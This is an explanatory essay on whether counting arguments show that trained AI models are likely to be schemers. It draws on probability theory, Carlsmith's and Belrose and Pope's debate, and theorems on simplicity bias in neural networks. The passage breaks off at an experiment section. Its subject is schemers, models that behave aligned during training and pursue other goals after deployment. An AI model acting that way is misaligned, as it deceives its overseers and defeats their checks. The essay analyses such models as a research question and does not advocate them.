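If he is right, nothing about the probability of scheming follows from the number of goals, functions or parameter settings alone. Belrose and Pope accept this conclusion, but Carlsmith questioned it in a reply to their essay. He asked how likely they would think it is that Mortimer P. Snodgrass is the one murderer in a town of 1,000 people, or that someone who wakes up in one of 1,000 white rooms is in room 734. Nobody designed these situations to be fair, as people design dice, yet it is tempting to spread one's belief roughly evenly over the people or the rooms. Carlsmith thinks critics of indifference need to explain why that is reasonable here and unreasonable for goals.

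Huemer adds that evidence can only change probabilities somebody already has. Without starting probabilities, no amount of data would make a scientific theory likely.

### Huemer's rule and the nature of goals

Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but assigns equal probabilities only at the most explanatorily basic level, and works out all other probabilities from those. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, and parts than wholes.

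His simplest example is a lamp. Someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green marbles, then turns the lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. Indifference between "on" and "off" gives the lamp a probability of 1/2 of being on, whereas indifference over the three colours gives 1/3. The colour determines the state of the lamp, so 1/3 is the right answer. In another example, scientists put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. The probability that it is in pain is then 0.025. Treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely would wrongly give 1/3.

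Huemer uses the rule to defend learning from experience. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time, and nobody knows the laws behind it. If every sequence of As and Bs is equally likely, the next result is A with probability 1/2, however many As have come before. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the problem with 1,000 ravens, each either black or white. Suppose the first 100 are all black. If every combination of colours for the rest is equally likely, the probability that all 1,000 are black is one in 2^900, or roughly one in 10^271. Huemer answers that the process has some fixed chance of producing A, which is more basic than the sequence of results. If every value of that chance is equally likely, then after i As in a row the probability of another is (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is 99% after 98 As.

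A function's table of outputs is also a sequence of results, so counting all functions equally repeats the mistake that Huemer identifies. His rule supports counting parameter settings instead, because a network implements its function because of its weights, much as the artificial brain is in pain because of its physical state. For the two-input unit with 27 settings, counting settings gives "always 0" a share of 12/15 after training, instead of the 1/4 it gets from counting functions.

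Belrose and Pope saw that the same rule might save the counting argument for scheming. Suppose a trained network contains a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. The goal then causes the behaviour, so goals are more basic than functions. Huemer's rule would therefore permit indifference over goals and forbid it over functions. The overfitting parallel counts functions, so it would fail, while the counting argument for scheming would survive. Belrose and Pope call this view of goals goal realism. On the opposing view, goal reductionism, a goal is a summary that people apply to a pattern of behaviour. Behaviour is then more basic than goals, and counting goals is like counting the states of the lamp.

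"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" argues for reductionism about goals partly on engineering grounds. A network usually does better if developers train all of it for one task than if they assemble it from reusable parts. A separate goal slot would require the network to store information that is useless for its present goal and might matter only for another.

Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit objective can be a poor guide to behaviour. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect a search over an enormous number of plans to find ones that exploit the estimator's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to find a plot to blackmail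 the hospital into cancelling surgery, even though one might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits.

Carlsmith gives an opposing example, in which a person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. The person has in mind both the goal and how the ticket serves it, so the goal seems to be part of what explains the behaviour. An AI that reasoned about explicit goals as well as a strategic human does would also have goals in this sense. Carlsmith accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in some weaker sense. One of the essay's authors replied that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals, and that the argument against realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

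The hospital example shows that an objective inside a system can differ from the goal its behaviour suggests, but it doesn't rule out a trained system that resembles the traveller. The traveller shows that such minds exist, but not how often training produces them. When people disagree about which level is basic, Huemer suggests giving equal probability to the competing theories, here realism and reductionism, and then using each theory to decide what to count.

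Even realism would not justify counting goals. A trained network's weights determine what fills its goal slot, and training produced those weights. Goals might be more basic than behaviour, but weights would be more basic than both. Indifference over goals would make sense only if something unrelated to training filled the slot, as in the imagined program that reads its goal from leftover random bits.

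Huemer's rule also doesn't settle which possibilities to list at the basic level. Robert Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, considers the hypothesis that a process had a fixed chance of producing A until now and has no chance from now on. This predicts every past observation as well as the hypothesis of a permanently fixed chance. If the two start out equally likely, they stay equally likely after any run of As, and the probability of another A settles near 1/2 however long the run becomes. A schemer poses a similar problem, since it behaves like an aligned model throughout training and differently afterwards. Expecting the process or the model to stay the same requires a reason to give the unchanging hypothesis more weight, and indifference doesn't provide one. Smithson also doubts that Huemer's rule tells us how to treat the cube factory.

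### Requiring the answer to respect symmetries

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle in another way. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto Bertrand's circle and noted that the problem does not specify the circle's size or position. If there is a single answer, it must stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves slightly. He called this indifference between problems rather than between events.

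The requirement about size leaves only distributions in which the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is a positive number. This excludes choosing the two ends uniformly, because straws that crossed one circle in that pattern would cross a smaller circle inside it in a different pattern. Choosing the midpoint uniformly corresponds to q = 2, and choosing its distance from the centre uniformly corresponds to q = 1. A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint is within R/2 of the centre, so the probability that a chord is longer than the triangle's side is (1/2)^q. The requirement about position excludes every value except q = 1, so this probability is 1/2.

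Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the prediction. Jaynes accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle, but he claimed that someone too clumsy to be sure of hitting the circle could not consistently produce different patterns on different circles.

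Drory (2015) argues that symmetry doesn't select a unique answer, because the same symmetries impose different mathematical requirements depending on how one imagines the chords being generated. Each of Bertrand's three answers satisfies one version of these requirements. On this account, Jaynes obtained 1/2 because he had assumed that the chords were straws falling from above.

Van Fraassen tries the method on other quantities. If a quantity must be positive and its unit of measurement is arbitrary, the only suitable distribution spreads probability evenly over the logarithm, so the range from 1 to 10 gets the same probability as the range from 10 to 100. This solves the cube factory problem as long as the range excludes zero. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of an edge below 2 cm is 0.631, whether one works with edges or areas. But the method fails for a glass that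 holds 10 cc of water and wine, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half is water is 0.267 if one uses water's share of the total, and 0.5 if one uses the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes suspected that mixture problems of this kind have more symmetries than any single solution could satisfy.

In machine learning, the method can go badly wrong when applied to functions. Reversing a yes-or-no function's output on one unseen input produces another function that fits the training data just as well. If probabilities must stay the same under all such reversals, every fitting function gets equal probability, which brings back the false prediction that networks overfit. The method can't be applied to goals, because there is no agreed set of changes that leave the problem the same. Weights do have known symmetries. Any distribution that treats a layer's hidden units alike respects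 the freedom to swap those units, but the freedom to rescale their weights is harder to handle.

### Whether parameter space is privileged

Parameter settings are more basic than functions in Huemer's sense, and training operates on them, but "volume in parameter space" still has no single natural meaning. In theory, a weight can be any real number. A uniform density over an infinite line adds up to infinity, so it can't be scaled to a total of one. A uniform distribution therefore needs limits on the weights, and the results depend on those limits.

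The 27-setting unit shows this even with whole numbers. Suppose its designer removes −1 from the permitted values of the bias b. Then 6 settings fit the two training examples, down from 15, and 4 of those 6 implement "always 0". The share of "always 0" falls from 80% to 67%, and the unit can no longer express AND.

The effect is larger if the parameters vary continuously. If both input weights and the bias are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, "always 0" accounts for 72% of the settings that fit. The share falls to 52% if the bias instead ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and rises to 97% if it ranges from −10 to 10. Rewriting the unit's formula to add 10b instead of b also raises the share from 72% to 97%, even with all three parameters still between −1 and 1.

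In larger networks, rescaling can change volumes enormously without changing any function. For example, a ReLU unit might have 64 incoming weights, a bias and 10 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights maps any small region of settings to one that implements exactly the same functions but has 2^65 × 2^−10 = 2^55 times the volume, a factor of about 36 quadrillion. One can repeat this step indefinitely, so if weights can be arbitrarily large, each such set of functions fills an infinite volume, and comparing volumes can't show which set takes up more of the space. Smooth changes of coordinates do preserve some features of volume, including the learning coefficient, the exponent that measures how fast the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as the permitted excess loss falls.

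A real computer has only finitely many possible weight settings, but this does not remove the problem, because the standard formats for storing weights space numbers unevenly. They have as many values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 1/4 and 1/2. In the common 32-bit format, only about 4% of the bit patterns stand for numbers with a size between 0.001 and 1. Giving each pattern equal probability would therefore make nearly every weight tiny or huge because of the storage format, which has nothing to do with learning.

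### The distribution that developers use

Belrose's preferred measure, the initialisation distribution, avoids these choices, and Belrose is right that it requires no appeal to indifference about the starting weights. Bertrand's question has a definite answer once someone specifies how the chords are drawn, and a network's initialisation program specifies how its weights are drawn. The distribution's total probability is one. It also doesn't matter how the network is written, because an engineer who writes 10b in place of b can draw b from a range one-tenth as wide and get the same units with the same probabilities.

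Someone who accepts Huemer's rule should reach the same distribution. The starting weights help cause the trained ones, and a random-number generator produces the starting weights from a number called a seed. Giving every seed equal probability reproduces the initialisation distribution almost exactly. People who accept indifference and people who reject it can therefore agree about how likely each function is at the start.

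But they agree only about networks that have not learned anything. Gyges points out that drawing a mind at random would amount to initialising a very large network and never training it, and that such a network outputs nothing or noise. A claim about capable models has to connect the starting distribution to the trained network. One way is to follow what training does to the weights. Another is to assume that training finds well-performing settings roughly in proportion to their initial volume. The fact that initialisation is a real process does not support that assumption.

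Developers also choose the starting distribution, and two laboratories can choose differently, so a probability based on it describes a particular training recipe rather than AI in general. Training also usually happens in several stages. By the time developers begin rewarding a model for completing long tasks, its weights already reflect a great deal of text, so the initial random draw poorly describes where the search for a goal begins.

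### Counting as a guard against overconfidence

Carlsmith makes a much weaker claim for his hazy counting argument than that some space is the right one for applying indifference. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he returns to Bob's choice of restaurant, this time in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and a single Indian one. Carlsmith would give a "hefty" probability to Bob having eaten at a Chinese restaurant and would find it strange to be confident that he hadn't.

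He then adapts the story to the overfitting parallel. Suppose Bob spent another day playing golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about how he spent that day, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our view of his dinner much. It would matter more if Bob had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants. Critics of the scheming argument would need similarly direct evidence that training favours some property schemers lack. Carlsmith doubts that consistent behaviour across training data and new data is such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. If training favours simplicity, that may favour schemers.

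This is a good reason not to conclude that scheming is very unlikely just because counting failed in another case, but it doesn't establish how large a hefty probability is. The restaurant count is also more informative than a count of goals. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants only if many of its people eat Chinese food, so the count is indirect evidence of what a resident like Bob enjoys. No similar process makes the number of conceivable goals reflect what gradient descent tends to produce.

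The May 2026 post that describes the general pattern of counting arguments also uses Bertrand's chords. It argues that a count of goals can mislead just as a Mercator map does when it makes Greenland look nearly as large as Africa. On this view, describing a future AI by its goals alone simplifies something far more complicated, and the apparent proportions depend on how one simplifies it. A commenter answered that the same problem arises in choosing a space, because one could spread one's uncertainty over many spaces, and minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objections.

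The commenter argued that some ways of dividing up the possibilities are clearly worse than others, since nobody would give even odds that a superintelligent AI will spend its time building anime cat-girls. The commenter also considered every possible setting of the weights in a gigantic network, with each weight stored in a fixed number format. Some settings would produce a superintelligent network, but the commenter expected only a vanishingly small fraction of these networks to be friendly. Friendliness would be common only if somebody had built very specific information into the distribution over settings.

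The author considered this a more reasonable starting point, but offered a parallel from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Yet evolution repeatedly produces legs because natural selection favours them. The author thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours "don't kill us" as reliably as natural selection favours legs.

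The commenter is probably right that friendliness is rare in most spaces that nobody designed with friendliness in mind. The same is true of any specific property, including useful ones that training regularly produces. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, another participant asked why such an argument doesn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. The rarity of friendliness therefore shows that something has to select for it, but not whether training does.

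By the end, the two were closer than they had seemed. The author granted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the counting is from how developers actually train systems. The commenter said that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds, and illustrated this with invented figures. A superintelligent network with random weights might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. One built from a model that had learned from existing data might have about a 20% chance, and further training might raise that to perhaps 50%.

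## Theorems on why simple functions fill more parameter space

A network's architecture and the distribution of its starting weights determine the parameter-space volume of every function. Nobody can calculate these volumes one by one for a large network, but several theorems bound them and give good reason to expect simple functions to fill far more space than complex ones. The theorems measure simplicity in different ways, and none of them describes gradient descent.

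### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

The first result concerns random programs. If coin tosses choose each bit of a program, as in Solomonoff's theory, the probability P(x) that a universal machine outputs x obeys Levin's coding theorem:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and c is a constant that does not depend on x. The left half holds because the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the probability of x. The right half means that an output can't be probable only because many long programs produce it, since any such output also has a short program.

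A neural network with fixed weights is not a universal machine. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version of the theorem for any map that has finitely many inputs and always finishes its calculation. They argue that someone who has the map can run it on every input and list each output with the share of inputs that produces it. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard technique, then gives each output a binary label, with shorter labels for more common outputs. An output with probability P gets a label of about log2(1/P) + 1 bits.

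For the unit with 27 settings, "always 0" has a probability of 12/27 and gets a 3-bit label, while AND has a probability of 1/27 and gets a 6-bit label. Given the map, a label identifies its function, so the function's shortest description can't be much longer than its label. Probable functions therefore have short descriptions.

This much is a proof, but it concerns descriptions that take the map for granted. If the map is itself simple, having it hardly shortens the description of a typical output, and one can use the ordinary complexity instead. Dingle and colleagues estimate that complexity by data compression and add two constants to absorb the errors. Valle Pérez and colleagues write the result as

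P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the parameter-space volume of f, and K(f) is now its estimated complexity. The positive constant a corrects the scale of the estimate. It is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions, divided by the largest complexity among them. The constant b shifts the whole upper bound up or down, and without further information the best guess is about 0. Dingle and colleagues call this formula an ansatz, an assumed form that experiments have to test.

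Valle Pérez and colleagues apply the formula to the parameter-function map. This map is easy to describe because it only involves putting the parameters into the architecture and evaluating the network on every input. For a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, a typical function takes about 128 bits to describe. If a = 1 and b = 0, the upper bound on its probability is 2^−128. The bound for a function with a 28-bit description is 2^−28, which is 2^100 times as high. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the bound gives no reason to expect larger networks to overfit more.

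Simplicity bias can disappear when the map is not simple. Dingle and colleagues tested a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s, then turns each resulting number into a 1 or a 0 according to its sign. This resembles one layer of a simple network with fixed weights. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The random table contained a lot of information, and that information determined which outputs were common. Simplicity bias appeared when the researchers built the table by repeatedly shifting one simple row.

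Fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train a network that has already learned from text, raises the same difficulty. The map from weight changes to functions then includes the pretrained weights, possibly billions of them, so it is far from simple. The proved version of the bound still holds, but it limits the volume of functions that are hard to describe even given the pretrained network. A complicated goal could have a short description given that network if the pretraining text covered the goal at length.

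### Why a ceiling does not make simple functions likely

The formula puts an upper bound on a function's probability, but no lower bound. XOR has a very short description, yet no setting of a perceptron's parameters implements it, so its probability is zero. The bound even allows all functions to be equally probable. This happens in a system whose parameters are the 128 entries of its output table, plus some that it never uses. Every table then has probability 2^−128, which is about the upper bound for the most complex tables and far below the bound for simple ones. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that the bound does not force a map to be biased, and only describes the bias if there is one.

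The theorem alone therefore can't refute the uniform count over functions. Refuting it also requires evidence that networks have a strong bias, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) acknowledges that researchers still do not fully understand which systems show simplicity bias.

A second gap is that the bound limits individual functions, not whole classes of them, which matters more for arguments about classes of goals. There can be up to about 2^k functions with a complexity of k bits, and each can fill at most about 2^−k of parameter space, so together they could fill nearly all of it. Dingle and colleagues point out that a simple output can be much more likely than any particular complex one while complex outputs as a group remain more likely than simple ones. The bound is therefore consistent with the argument that there are many possible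 schemers, each a little more complicated than an aligned model.

A simple output can fall far below the ceiling on its probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives an example from RNA, a chain molecule whose sequence of chemical letters determines how it folds. Two folded shapes of a 15-letter chain have the same estimated complexity, but random sequences produce one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, and only highly ordered sequences produce it.

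They also prove that such exceptions, counting all outputs at least Δ bits below their ceilings, have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to an unknown constant factor. If that factor is 1, outputs at least 10 bits below their ceilings have a combined probability of no more than 0.2%. A random draw will therefore usually produce an output near its ceiling. This doesn't show that any particular simple function, such as the one developers intend, is probable.

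### From a function's probability to a guarantee

The probability of the correct function determines how many examples are enough to learn it. Suppose a learner uses Guess and Check, drawing random parameter settings until one fits all N training examples, and each draw gives the correct function with probability p. The learner needs 1/p draws on average to hit the correct function, so it will usually stop by then. But it may stop earlier at a wrong function that also fits the examples. A function that is wrong on a share r of all inputs fits N independent examples with probability (1 − r)^N, which is at most e^(−rN). Among 1/p draws, we should therefore expect at most e^(−rN)/p wrong functions that fit, and this number becomes small once N is well above ln(1/p)/r.

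PAC-Bayes theorems make this reasoning precise. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the starting distribution, or prior, from which the learner draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version for a learner that samples from the prior among the functions that fit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, its expected error rate r satisfies

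−ln(1 − r) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2N/δ)] / (N − 1).

U is the set of functions that fit the training examples, and P(U) is their combined probability. The correct function belongs to U, so P(U) is at least p.

With 10,000 yes-or-no examples and a δ of 5%, if all functions are equally likely, P(U) is 2^−10,000 and the formula limits the error rate to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If the correct function alone has a probability of 2^−1,000, the limit falls to 6.8%. Even a tiny probability can therefore give a useful limit, as long as it is far larger than it would be if all functions were equally likely.

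Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated such limits for image classifiers trained on 10,000 pictures sorted into two groups, estimating P(U) with the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network (a design that applies the same small filters across the whole image) had an error rate of 2.3%, against a limit of 13.4%. On colour photographs, its error rate was 32.0% and the limit was 48.5%. A simpler, fully connected network had a limit of 51.8% on the photographs, which guarantees nothing. The limits also depended on how widely the random weights were spread, and they rose above 50% when the researchers used the much narrower spread they had measured in trained networks.

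For questions about alignment, the greater weakness is that the guarantee covers only the average error on inputs from the same source as the training examples. If the correct function has probability 2^−1,000, the argument would need roughly 700 million examples to exclude a model that misbehaves on one input in a million. No number of examples would exclude a model that misbehaves only in situations that training never includes.

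### Weights that do not matter

A PAC-Bayes guarantee requires the correct function to have a reasonably high probability, which the coding-theorem bound can't establish. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on this probability from redundancy in the network's weights. If a function needs only some of the weights, the others can take any value, and every combination of their values adds to the function's volume.

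Hubinger's tapes work in the same way, because a short program leaves most of the tape free. Buzaglo and colleagues discuss a similar learner, which reads a string of bits up to the first "END" and ignores the rest. They then remove the redundancy by permitting only strings that stop at "END", all equally likely. The language and the functions stay the same, but functions with short descriptions lose their advantage over those with long ones, because that advantage came from the ignored bits.

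Buzaglo and colleagues call the network that learns the student, and assume that a narrower network, the teacher, gives the correct answer to every input. Each of the student's weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. In the simplest case there are I inputs, one layer of hidden units and no biases. The student has H hidden units and the teacher has T. The student implements the teacher's function if T of its units copy the teacher's and all its other units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units then have no effect. This fixes I·T + H weights, so

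P(teacher's function) ≥ Q^−(I·T + H).

Suppose there are 10 inputs, the teacher has 2 hidden units, the student has 100, and each weight takes one of 16 values (4 bits). The student has 1,100 weights, or 4,400 bits, so each setting of the weights has a probability of 2^−4,400. Copying the teacher fixes 120 weights, or 480 bits, and leaves 980 free. The teacher's function therefore has a probability of at least 2^−480. According to the theorem, about 6,900 examples are enough for a random network that fits them to have an error rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. A standard bound that counts all the student's weights would require about 61,000 examples.

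In deeper networks, a copied unit must also take no input from the surplus units in the previous layer, which fixes more weights. Fewer parameters have to be fixed if each unit has an adjustable multiplier, as in many practical designs, because setting the multiplier to zero turns the whole unit off.

The theorem explains why a wide network need not overfit, but not why greater width often helps. If the student in the example had 1,000 hidden units, the guarantee would require about 57,000 examples instead of 6,900, since each surplus unit needs an outgoing weight of exactly zero. The assumption about the teacher is also hard to check. ResNet50 is a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters. To account for an error rate of 25% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the bound would need a teacher with about 159,000 parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues can't confirm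 that such a teacher exists, because ordinary training may fail to find a network that small even if there is one.

With continuous weights, no setting copies the teacher exactly, so the researchers had to assume that the training examples lie some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch on or its answer changes. They proved this version only for networks with one hidden layer, and for random data the distance was often close to the limit of numerical precision.

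The lower limit on volume applies to every function that a narrow network can compute, including a schemer's function if such a network could implement a schemer.

### Volume near the best settings

Almost any small change to a real-valued weight changes the network's function slightly, so exact equality between functions is a poor standard for grouping weight settings. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures the volume of settings that are nearly as good as the best one. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics whose assumptions are weak enough to yield useful results about neural networks.

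Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The smaller it is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a slowly changing correction, and c is a positive constant. The theorem requires a bounded parameter space and an analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes around every point. Networks with ReLU units may not have an analytic loss, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

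Two losses on the square where w1 and w2 both run from −1 to 1 show the difference:

- With the loss w1² + w2², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.
- With the loss w1²·w2², the minimum is zero along both axes, and the good settings form a cross. Their area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.00031 and the cross about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much. At ε = 0.00000001 the ratio is about 130,000. Both losses have two parameters but different values of λ, so the number of parameters does not determine λ. Statisticians call a model regular if its loss rises like a bowl in every direction from a single best setting. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks are usually singular, with curves or surfaces of equally good settings, and their λ is less than d/2.

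The cross also arises in a simple network where one input x passes through one hidden unit with no threshold, so the output is w1·w2·x. If the correct output is always 0 and the inputs have an average square of 1, the average squared error is w1²·w2². Setting either weight to zero solves the task and leaves the other weight free, which is the redundancy that Buzaglo and colleagues use. If the correct output is x/2 instead, the value of one weight fixes the other. At ε = 0.0001, the good settings for this task have an area of about 0.028, an eighth of the area for "always 0". Both tasks have λ = 1/2, but m is 1 for the second.

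The volume at a particular ε matters for learning because, after N examples, a Bayesian learner gives the region around a solution a total weight of roughly V(1/N). The learner multiplies the prior weight of each setting by e^(−N × excess loss), so settings with an excess loss below about 1/N keep most of their weight and the rest lose most of theirs. After 10,000 examples, a solution shaped like the cross would have about 700 times the weight of one shaped like the disc, if both were equally accurate. If the cross's loss were 0.00066 higher, that advantage would disappear. After a million examples, the same difference in loss would make the cross's weight negligible compared with the disc's. A Bayesian learner can therefore favor a simpler, less accurate solution early on and switch to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

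### What survives a change of coordinates

Rescaling a network's weights can change a volume by any factor, as the ReLU example showed, but λ is more stable. Suppose the weights are replaced with new coordinates, and the conversion is smooth in both directions. Over a bounded region, the conversion stretches small volumes by a factor that lies between two fixed positive numbers. However small ε is, V(ε) changes only by a factor between those numbers, which can change the constant c but not the exponent λ. For example, if w1 is measured on a scale twice as fine, the disc's area doubles from 0.00031 to 0.00063, but dividing ε by 100 still divides the area by 100.

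The conversion has to be smooth in both directions. In the earlier example, one engineer stores a weight and another stores its cube. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the weight's distance from its best value. If the best value is 1, both engineers get λ = 1/2. If it is 0, the first gets 1/2 and the second gets 3/2, because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero. Two architectures that can compute exactly the same functions may therefore favour different ones, and λ depends on the architecture, though not on changes of units.

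λ is stable because it ignores constant factors, but these are negligible only when ε is extremely small. For example, a steep valley with loss 100,000,000·w1², where w2 is free, has λ = 1/2, so it must eventually be larger than the disc as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.0001, however, the disc is nearly 80 times as large, and the valley overtakes it only when ε is below about 0.000000016. For a Bayesian learner, that corresponds to more than 60 million examples. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data a particular network needs before λ becomes a reliable guide.

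### Volume as a description length

Picking out a region that fills a share s of parameter space takes log2(1/s) bits, just as choosing one of eight equal boxes takes three bits. The square has an area of 4, so at ε = 0.0001 the disc takes 13.6 bits to specify and the cross takes 4.2. Larger regions have shorter descriptions because the weights need less precision.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to connect singular learning theory to the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. They construct a code that first specifies a function, to a precision that the amount of data justifies, and then uses it to compress N examples. Compared with a code designed by someone who already knew the true source of the data, the extra length is

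λ log N − (m − 1) log log N,

plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. For a regular model with d parameters, the leading term would be (d/2) log N. Urdshals and colleagues also found that language models with higher estimates of λ generally tolerated less rounding of their weights.

Their code gives short descriptions to functions that fill a large part of one architecture's parameter space, so "large volume" and "short description" mean almost the same thing, but only if the description is written in the language of that network. A function with a short computer program could still require very precise weights. A program's length is also fixed, whereas the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights grows with the logarithm of the number of data points, because more data justify more precision. A commenter on an earlier post about this connection went further, arguing that Kolmogorov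 complexity is central to Solomonoff's theory only because the theory uses a countable set of hypotheses.

That post, *Proof idea*, had proposed that Bayesian learning on transformers (the architecture of most language models) or recurrent networks might be provably equivalent to Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited time and memory. If so, conclusions about programs would also apply to networks, which Belrose doubted in the exchange with Hubinger. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) splits the question into two conjectures. The first is that a learner using limited programs would predict nearly as well as one using a given network, because a program can simulate the network. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true. The second is the converse, that the network would predict nearly as well as the programs, and Bushnaq expects this to fail for many architectures.

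The second conjecture was hard to prove even for transformers that can write out intermediate steps. A network that imitates a short program has many surplus weights, which count as free only if they can take any value without disturbing the calculation. Bushnaq's constructions kept needing extra weights to prevent such disturbance, which multiplied the program's effective length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would have a guaranteed share of only 2^−2,000 instead of 2^−1,000. The ratio between the shares of two programs that differ by 100 bits could change from 2^100 to 2^200. If the factor varied between programs, the ratio could shift in either direction.

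*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are training objectives for transformers that reward short descriptions, with guarantees similar to those for Kolmogorov complexity. These objectives are designed to favor simplicity, so their existence does not show that ordinary training favors it too.

Bushnaq proved a bound that doesn't require new inputs to resemble the training examples. The bound measures prediction error in bits, so giving the correct answer a probability of 1/2 is an error of one bit and giving it 1/4 is an error of two. For any parameter setting w*, some share of parameter space makes nearly the same predictions as w* on every possible input. If that share is 2^-C, a Bayesian learner's total error exceeds that of w* by at most C bits, plus a small allowance per example for the imperfect match.

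If C is 1,000, w* is always right and the allowance is negligible, the learner can assign the correct answer a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, however much the inputs change. But the learner has to be told the correct answer after every prediction, including those it makes after deployment. Many of the 1,000 may also remain when an unfamiliar situation arises, and a schemer might need only one opportunity.

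The bound uses a volume more relevant to alignment than the one in Watanabe's formula. Watanabe's V(ε) includes every parameter setting that performs well on the training distribution, so it includes both an aligned model and a schemer that behaves identically there. The formula gives the size of the whole region but not how much of it each kind of model occupies. Bushnaq's volume would separate the two because they behave differently on some possible input.

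### Random sampling and gradient descent

These guarantees all apply to a learner that samples settings in proportion to their prior weight, but gradient descent follows a path through parameter space instead. For example, when the correct output of the one-unit network is always 0, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w1² − w2² constant. A network that starts at w1 = 0.9 and w2 = 0.1 therefore ends near w1 = 0.894 and w2 = 0. The starting point determines where on the cross the network stops, and nothing draws it towards the wider parts. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*, a commenter doubts the Bayesian explanation of generalisation because learning by local steps is typically a completely different algorithm from Bayesian sampling.

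Buzaglo and colleagues partly answer this by showing that, once there are enough training examples, adding more exponentially shrinks the share of fitting parameter settings that generalise badly. A training algorithm would have to strongly favour this tiny set to generalise badly, which makes accidental overfitting less plausible. But training can still find functions with a small volume, as it does when networks are deliberately overfitted. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that SGD may favour large, flat regions even more than expected from their volume, which would strengthen the preference for simplicity.

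Even if training did sample by volume, the theorems would not settle the dispute about schemers. Simplicity bias would strengthen Hubinger's argument if he is right that deceptive models have shorter descriptions, but it would count against schemers if strategic reasoning takes more weights than it saves. The theorems bound some of the volumes that Turner's repaired count would need, but they don't specify which functions belong to which goal.

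## Experiments that draw networks at random

The theorems limit how much parameter space a complex function can fill, but they don't prove that any real network strongly favours simple functions. Researchers can test whether a network does by drawing its weights at random, recording which function it implements, and repeating this millions or billions of times. The share of draws that produce a function estimates its parameter-space volume. Other experiments test whether gradient descent finds functions in the same proportions.

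### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random parameters for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one yes-or-no output. The network has 2,001 parameters and can express almost all of the 2^128 functions of its inputs. They used several Gaussian (bell-shaped) and uniform distributions, taking 10 billion samples from one and 10 million from each of the others.

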